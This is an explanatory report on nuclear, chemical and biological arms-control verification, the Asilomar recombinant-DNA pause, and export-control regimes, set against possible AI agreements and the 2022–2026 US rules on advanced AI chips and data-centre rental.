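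START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons. Its successor New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country told the other where its missiles and bombers were, reported any changes, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspected side opened the front of a missile but laid a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built. Each side relied on its satellites and spies, rather than inspectors, to search for secret bases.

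Baker found only one government accusation of serious secret cheating under these three treaties. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Detection seems to have worked here, but it didn't bring Russia back into compliance.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, objecting to American inspections while NATO was supporting Ukraine. Russia also stopped exchanging the required data, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes, though both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits.

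Russia apparently stayed within the limits of its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Washington never accused it of exceeding them, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, argues there that the legal limits themselves held Russia back, and that American intelligence could tell whether it was cheating. Russia may also simply not have wanted more deployed warheads.

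New START expired on 5 February 2026 and no treaty has replaced it. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov found such an informal extension hard to imagine, and a six-month deal would have ended in August anyway. In late September, Peskov said talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

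The main American objection to a treaty with Russia alone is that it leaves out China, which has over 600 warheads and is building more. China answers that it would be unfair to make it join while the United States and Russia have far larger arsenals, which experts estimate at roughly 4,000 warheads each.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 1980 the number was about seven, and today it is nine. Kennedy was describing a danger rather than making a careful forecast, so the gap between his figure and the actual number doesn't measure what the NPT achieved.

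Supporters of the treaty point out that no country has built a nuclear weapon while a member. The treaty also assures each government that its neighbours are not secretly arming, which removes one reason to start a weapons programme. Sceptics answer that the governments that most wanted a bomb either stayed out or left, as North Korea did. Many of those that joined may never have intended to build one.

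Seven states are known to have pursued nuclear weapons as members, in a count that Baker cites, and their histories mostly support the sceptics:

- South Korea stopped in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which also guaranteed its security.
- Iraq's programme ended after its defeat in 1991.
- Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States.
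- Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007.
- Yugoslavia abandoned its effort by itself.
- North Korea left the treaty and succeeded.
- Iran's case is still open.

Routine inspection did not by itself end any of these programmes. But such a list can include only governments that started a programme. If the treaty persuaded others not to start one, their decisions left little evidence.

Security guarantees probably explain much of the restraint of rich American allies such as Germany and Japan, which have the skills to build a bomb. They explain less about Sweden, which was neutral when it gave up its nuclear plans in the 1960s. Cost and technical difficulty, increased by the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export controls, must have stopped some countries, but Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite being poor. Military force destroyed the Syrian reactor, but in Iran it also left inspectors unable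 to monitor the uranium.

These causes also work together. Governments can apply pressure only if they know about a programme in time, and an IAEA finding carries more weight abroad than an accusation from a rival's intelligence service. Sanctions are easier to justify because the treaty makes a weapons programme a breach of law. The treaty and its inspections probably made the other pressures more effective, but nobody has a good way to calculate how many more states would have acquired nuclear weapons without them.

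### What carries over to AI

Baker compares this history with one possible AI agreement, a set of rules for training very large models on specialised chips. Such chips are dual-use, like nuclear plants, and both governments and companies own them. Inspectors could keep accounts of chips much as they do of uranium. They would also have to work near valuable secrets, but the soft covers on the missiles show that this is sometimes possible. An AI agreement might be easier in one respect, because far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can supply uranium and nuclear equipment.

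AI differs from nuclear weapons in what inspectors could measure. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can sample, while training a forbidden model leaves no obvious equivalent. AI inspectors might also have to establish what a chip had been computing, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that experts from rival countries can check a physical measurement against an objective standard but have no comparable method for detecting that an AI system will cause harm.

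Baker still thinks the main foreseeable obstacles could become no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame, provided engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips. He recommends starting with a limited system, because each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one.

States' willingness to accept inspections may be the larger problem. Finke argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war would be an unacceptable disaster, and he assumes that governments negotiating limits on AI would take its dangers as seriously. Baker was less sure in 2023, noting that the danger of nuclear weapons had been clearly demonstrated before anyone negotiated inspections, while some risks from AI were still speculative.

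## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors, one without

Nuclear inspectors track a few rare materials through a fairly small number of plants. Chemists and biologists work in many thousands of companies, hospitals and universities, often with equipment that could also make weapons. In this respect, chemistry and biology resemble AI more than nuclear power does.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has a support office in Geneva with a handful of staff and no inspectors.

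### How the chemical treaty works

The CWC counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to disinfect water, but using it in a bomb is illegal. Nobody could monitor every chemical this way, so the treaty sorts the most worrying ones into three "schedules", with stricter rules for those that have fewer civilian uses.

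| Category | Example | Civilian use | Yearly output that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX | Almost none; no state may hold more than a tonne in total | 100 g at a medical or research laboratory |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | 30 tonnes |
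| Other organic chemicals | Formaldehyde | Resins | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Companies report their output to their own government, which sends the OPCW a declaration every year. The OPCW then picks sites to inspect, giving two days' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five for a Schedule 3 plant. Its inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration. The American Chemical Society describes these routine visits as cooperative. By June 2014, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared.

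The OPCW's proposed budget for 2027 would pay for 241 industry inspections. If there are still about 5,000 sites, inspectors would visit the average one about once every 20 years, although they go to the most dangerous plants much more often.

Routine visits cover only declared sites, the weakness Iraq exploited under the early nuclear rules. To address this, the CWC lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours, can stop the inspection. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors out of the site itself for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

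No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, though the OPCW completed a practice one in the United States in 2001. The United States accused Iran for years of breaking the treaty but never asked for an inspection. A government that makes such a request may have to reveal what its spies know, and it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. It may also face a challenge in return. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspicious state can instead ask the OPCW's Executive Council to clarify the matter, which carries less risk and reveals less.

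In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection, and questions their choice of one target. An inspection could have tested what they believed about that site, but it could not have punished the attack, which was the main purpose of the bombing.

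### What inspectors destroyed and what they missed

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Russia and the United States owned more than 90 per cent. Both missed the original deadline of 2007 and an extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Other members tolerated the delay because the two countries were open about it. Japan has been slower to deal with the weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. The Chinese delegation says Japan has missed four deadlines, according to the state-run Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

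The 72,304 tonnes include only what governments chose to declare. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 after rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people by Asharq Al-Awsat's count. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped to remove and destroy them. President Assad's government kept some weapons back and went on using them. In 2020 the OPCW formally accused Syria of using chemical weapons, the first time it had made that accusation against a member, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later.

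Inspectors noticed early on that Syria's declaration was inconsistent, but they could not resolve the problem while Assad was in power. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that Syria had settled only seven of the 26 questions raised since 2014. More than 100 locations might have been involved in the programme.

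Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Associated Press (2026) reports that they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). In August, the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

Even a willing government can lose evidence. Inspectors had asked Syria to preserve 75 suspicious gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. When they arrived in January 2026, officials told them the cylinders were gone. The next day, officials said a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

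Russia is the other serious case. In March 2018, months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it. Russia denies responsibility.

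Novichoks were not on the schedules at the time, and members added several in 2020. In August that year the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill, and OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the listed Novichoks but was not on the list. Its use was still illegal because the treaty defines weapons broadly. The definition also covers epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Navalny died in prison in 2024, and in February 2026 five European governments concluded that he had been poisoned with epibatidine. Arias noted that research on it as a painkiller had stopped because it was too toxic, so a government would struggle to explain why it had any.

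In Ukraine, each side accuses the other of chemical attacks. The OPCW has confirmed several times that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. Britain blamed Russia in a November 2026 speech, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero as *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It also praised a Ukrainian investigation that reached the same conclusion, and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible. Arias had told members in March that OPCW staff have a standing mandate to do this only in Syria, and that members have to decide case by case anywhere else. On reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, he said he had received no sufficiently substantiated request and had no authority to act on his own.

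### The biological treaty and Biopreparat

President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969. His officials thought such weapons had little military value, so they were willing to accept a ban that nobody could check. The Soviet Union would have refused inspectors anyway. Under the resulting treaty, a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

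The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors. From about 1973 it secretly built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose stated purpose was to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. Defectors later described work on antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax, and on smallpox for use in missiles.

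In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some eminent Western scientists found this plausible for years. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only when a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped in 1994 amid disputes over access, and Russia's main military laboratories stayed closed.

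### The protocol that failed in 2001

After these revelations, BWC members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and an inspectorate. Agreement came slowly, and in a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) even the words "future Organization" were in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they have not agreed on. By 2001 the chairman had a compromise under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them at random, and a member could request an investigation of a suspicious site.

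The United States rejected this text in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, that they would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk, and that the protocol might weaken export controls. Russia also objected, wanting the treaty to define agents and quantities more narrowly, and Iran, China and others attacked the controls on biological equipment set by the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting states. These governments might have blocked the protocol if the United States had accepted it, but most delegations were ready to keep negotiating.

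The American objection had some merit, because a state determined to cheat can leave a secret laboratory out of its declaration. Supporters of the protocol answered that visits would still make cheating harder, because a government would have to keep a false story consistent in front of experts for years. Weak inspection could be worse than none if it creates enough false confidence, and nobody has measured how much it creates in biology.

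Talks on verification made no progress for two decades. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the BWC "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and again discuss verification. The group was supposed to finish in December 2025 but did not, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting the same month, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

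The group came closer to agreement in 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that 93.5 per cent of the text was agreed, formally or informally, after the August session. That figure overstates the group's progress, because it works by consensus and no part is settled until the whole text is. Its chairman had set aside the hardest disputes, including one over trade sanctions and another over how far new bodies should need consensus. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings since 2006, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The United States also questioned whether verification measures could be "legally-binding".

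UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The draft would create two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to organise technical help for poorer members, and another working group to discuss verification. Even if the session succeeds, the BWC would still have no inspectors.

President Trump proposed a technical solution in September 2025, telling the UN that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". At a meeting in Geneva that December, American officials listed uses for AI such as screening DNA orders and helping states fill in forms. The Trench, whose writer attended the meeting, found almost nothing about how AI would verify compliance with the treaty.

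### Why germs are harder to inspect than nerve gas

An army that wants to fight with nerve agents needs tonnes of them, as well as the ingredients and a plant to mix them in. Inspectors can compare what a factory bought with what it sold. This accounting is far less useful for germs because they multiply. With unlimited food, a bacterium that divides every 30 minutes would have 2⁴⁸ descendants after a day, or about 280 trillion cells weighing a few hundred grams. A laboratory could therefore give one drop to a weapons programme and still account for every vial in its freezer.

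Inspectors can still detect a large biological weapons programme from the quantities of material it uses. In the 1990s UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, many times what its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. Those inspectors worked under Security Council resolutions imposed on a defeated country, and had far more power than any voluntary treaty is likely to give. Accounting for chemicals helps only against programmes of military size, because an attack like the Salisbury poisoning needs no more than a small bottle of nerve agent.

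Chemical traces are also easier to interpret than biological ones. Sarin breaks down into compounds that do not occur in nature and can last in soil for years. OPCW inspectors in Syria found a chemical agent and its breakdown products in the same sample, which is hard to explain innocently. Anthrax bacteria, by contrast, live in soil in many countries, and a vaccine maker has good reason to keep them. With genetic sequencing, inspectors can often identify the strain but seldom its intended use.

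Responsible Statecraft reports that, according to experts, much legitimate biological research could serve either medicine or weapons, and a weapons programme could be hidden in any of thousands of institutions. Inspectors can look for signs of a weapon, such as equipment for testing how germs spread through the air, but even these can be part of defensive research. Some chemicals, such as chlorine and phosgene, also have both civilian and military uses. But no company makes sarin for sale, and few biological substances would prove the existence of a weapons programme by their presence alone, as sarin would.

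Trade secrets made the difference larger. OPCW inspectors can set their instruments to report only whether a sample matches a chemical on the treaty's list, so they learn little about the rest of the sample. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a living strain that took years to develop. If an inspector carried away a few cells on a swab, a competitor could use them to grow the strain.

### Two industries, two treaties

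American chemical companies took part in the CWC negotiations from early on. They let officials run trial inspections in their plants and helped write the rules on confidential information. When the treaty came before the US Senate in 1997, their trade association lobbied for it.

They had selfish reasons. The CWC restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The companies also wanted to avoid any link with poison gas, and most of what inspectors wanted to see was not among their most closely guarded secrets.

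The American pharmaceutical industry opposed random visits to its plants under the BWC protocol. Its products depended more on secret processes than the chemical industry's did, it feared that a visit would start rumours about germ weapons, and it would not lose exports if the talks failed. Under President Clinton, American negotiators had already pressed for weaker visits, partly because of the industry's opposition.

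Industry's positions only partly explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not. The American government also had secret biodefence projects to protect and doubted that inspection would work in biology at all. Industry probably had more influence on how weak the draft biological protocol became than on the final decision to reject it. The chemical treaty's trade penalty seems the easiest part to copy, because it made joining profitable for companies that might otherwise have resisted.

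### Scientists regulate themselves at Asilomar

Biologists tried another approach in the 1970s, without a treaty. They had just learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxin genes, and to stop joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but no scientist is known to have gone against it.

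About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the seven-month general pause with graded precautions, so that riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous work.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. A university that ignored them could lose its grants, so within two years a voluntary pause had given way to rules that were a condition of funding. The NIH relaxed the rules starting in the late 1970s, as experiments turned out safer than people had feared.

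Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, although many said they would. Critics cite this exemption when they question whether Asilomar offers a model for commercial technology. In 1974 a few dozen laboratories led the field, most of them were publicly funded, and they risked little by delaying their work beyond losing the chance to publish first. Berg himself wrote in 2008 that scientists could speak freely at the time because most worked in public institutions, whereas many now worked for companies that put commercial interests first. Others object that the organisers left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, and that scientists were partly trying to keep legislators from intervening.

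The Asilomar conference did not address weapons, which was a large omission. Soviet biologists attended while their government was building a weapons programme, Biopreparat, around the same techniques. The conference changed what openly funded scientists did in their laboratories but had no effect on the Soviet programme.

### What the two treaties can show

The CWC's larger number of known violations does not show that inspection makes things worse. CWC members have used chemical weapons many times since 1997, while no BWC member is known to have used germs in war since 1975. But a gas attack leaves victims within minutes and a cloud that people can film, whereas a secret germ programme can go unnoticed for 15 years, as Biopreparat did. The BWC also has no inspectors, so outsiders have fewer chances to find violations, and its record may look better than it is.

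Guthrie credits the BWC with doing much to keep biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. If he is right, a ban can restrain states without inspection. Another possible explanation is that generals never much wanted a weapon that acts slowly and may infect their own troops. The Soviet programme counts against that explanation, at least for one superpower.

The treaties differ in too many other ways for anyone to isolate the effect of inspectors. Negotiators wrote the BWC during the Cold War and finished the CWC just after it, when Russia was unusually willing to accept foreign inspectors. The CWC also has a much larger budget, as well as detailed lists of chemicals and trade penalties.

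Comparing chemical weapons before and after 1997 avoids some of these problems, because the technology stayed much the same. In the 1980s, Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. At the time, a 1925 treaty banned using such weapons but not owning them, and it had no inspectors. Since 1997, states have destroyed nearly all known stockpiles under inspection, which they had no obligation to do before. Inspections made that disarmament credible and later produced evidence against Assad, but they did not stop him from using weapons he had hidden.

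AI shares features with both chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors could count training chips much as they count tonnes of chemicals. But anyone with access to a finished model's parameters can copy them as easily as a laboratory grows bacteria, and the copies have no physical quantity for inspectors to measure.

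## Export controls, from nuclear suppliers to AI chips

Treaties bind only the states that join them, but export controls can also slow a state that has agreed to nothing, by keeping it from buying what it needs. This works only if the main sellers act together, so exporting states coordinate their controls on sensitive goods through groups called supplier regimes.

### How a supplier regime works

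Suppose a German company wants to sell precision valves to a buyer who may be building uranium centrifuges.

1. The regime's members have agreed on a control list, which describes sensitive goods by technical measurements such as pressure or accuracy. The valves match an entry.
2. The list has no legal force until each government writes it into national law. The company therefore applies for a licence in Germany, and German officials decide.
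3. If they refuse, Germany notifies the other members. In most regimes the others then consult Germany before approving a similar sale, so the buyer can't easily turn to a French company.
4. Every member has to consent before the regime can change the list or admit a new member.
5. If France allows the sale anyway, the others can complain, but the regime has no power to punish it.

### CoCom and its successors

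The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, China. It was stricter than later regimes because one member could veto another's sale.

Exporters could still deceive CoCom. From 1982 to 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine got its licence by describing the machines as a simpler model. CoCom learned of the sale only in 1985, when a former employee of the trading company involved wrote to it. CoCom could not impose penalties itself, but Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine, and the US Congress barred both firms' products from the American market for three years. American officials blamed the machines for quieter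 Soviet submarines, although Soviet engineers had started making the submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

Soviet computers fell years behind Western ones, but central planning held the industry back too, so nobody can say how much of the gap CoCom caused. It closed in 1994. Four regimes operate today:

| Regime | Start | What prompted it | What it covers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
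| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | India's first nuclear test, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied | Nuclear goods and related dual-use equipment | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's chemical weapons, made partly from Western supplies | Chemical and biological materials and equipment | 42 countries and the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Fear of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons | Missiles and drones, above all those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | 35 |
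| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | The end of CoCom | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 |

Multilateral export control regimes have a mixed record. The Missile Technology Control Regime, along with American pressure, helped end Argentina's Condor II missile project around 1990, but North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan. The Australia Group made ingredients for nerve agents harder to buy, yet Syria still assembled the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared in 2013. China sold Pakistan reactors that other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group thought broke the group's guidelines, and suffered no penalty. The Wassenaar Arrangement includes Russia, so since 2022 it has struggled to agree on new controls, and Western members have adopted some of them nationally instead.

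The controls failed worst against the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. Pakistan built its enrichment plant partly with European components that the control lists did not yet cover. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using front companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Intelligence agencies, rather than licensing officials, tracked the network. In October 2003, Western governments had a ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The UN Security Council responded in 2004 by requiring every state to control such exports.

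### Encryption escapes

Export controls on software failed more quickly. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student used about 250 computers to find the key to a message encrypted this way in three and a half hours.

Foreigners could get stronger encryption than these products offered. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP, which used much longer keys, spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's source code in a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries,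 and the government lifted most of its export limits in 2000.

The controls also weakened everyone's security. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on the old export-grade keys.

### Why chips are easier to control

Chips, unlike software, cannot be downloaded, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML has shipped none of these machines to China under an export licence. A government that can influence these three companies can restrict most of the world's supply of frontier AI chips.

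The United States also claims authority over many foreign-made goods if American technology or software went into making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this claim to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The United States coordinated its equipment controls with Japan and the Netherlands, but the chip rules are mostly American decisions that foreign companies have to obey.

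### How the American rules changed

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for selling the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to stay within the limits. BIS closed this gap a year later. It said the controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

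The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, because later changes had made it unclear.

President Biden's administration went much further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for close allies and caps for many other countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that it also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided"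 and argued that it would squander America's technological lead.

In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on chip exports to China. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that it would consider case by case any applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, if the seller met security requirements.

Ten months later it tightened the rules again. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one in another country. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other restricted countries, or to their subsidiaries.

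A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes it to TechCrunch. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed for 90 days, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips for many ordinary uses, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model quickly.

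The rule counts data centres that pool their computing as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster between two sites. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also covers a non-Chinese customer who trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. If a data centre won't supply information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Chips already installed can also need authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and operators have 90 days to obtain it. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt.

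BIS already required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. US-based recipients are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to the UAE also need a licence unless everyone involved has prior approval. The new rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters.

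### Smuggling, renting and the effect on China

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, so either officials catch a small share of the trade or the middle estimate is too high.

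Suspected smuggling can also go unresolved for a long time. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that the Treasury and other agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a list of suspected smugglers, and that a senator accused the Commerce Department of failing to act on a classified warning from May. Nobody has proved the suspicions in court.

For Chinese companies, renting advanced chips probably matters more than smuggling them. Speakers in ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION* said TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was already a top customer of several American cloud companies. One estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024, and believed Chinese companies accounted for much of it.

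Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from overseas rental and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The smuggling figure is especially uncertain, given the range of estimates for 2024.

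These shares allow a rough estimate of how long the new rule would delay China. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year and the rule ends all overseas rental. China would have two thirds of the computing it would otherwise have had, and would reach each capability about seven months later (log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 years). If smuggling stopped as well, the delay would be about nine months. Chinese companies could shorten the delay by buying more domestic chips or by training on the outputs of American models.

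The effect of the earlier controls is harder to isolate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American companies also had more money and an earlier start, so this gap doesn't measure what the controls achieved.

Both supporters and critics of export controls cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 model came close to the leading American models in December 2024. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. This is stronger evidence of a loophole in the 2022 rule than of a general failure of export controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

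### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to organise its partners through Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply of minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI. It launched the group in December 2025, and by November 2026 there were 26 signatories, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

On 15 November the United States and nine of these partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, the agreement against theft and smuggling mentioned earlier. They also promised to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry relies on, VOA (2026) reports. According to A News, the signatories will set up working groups, and the American official in charge expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon. The declaration isn't binding and, as both outlets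 describe it, has no common control list, refusal notices or other features of a supplier regime.

BIS published its data centre rule the next day. Singapore and the UAE, which had just signed, needed new licences for American chips. Chip designers in Israel, another signatory, could no longer qualify as "authorized" under the rule. The United States evidently does not trust its partners' controls enough to rely on them.

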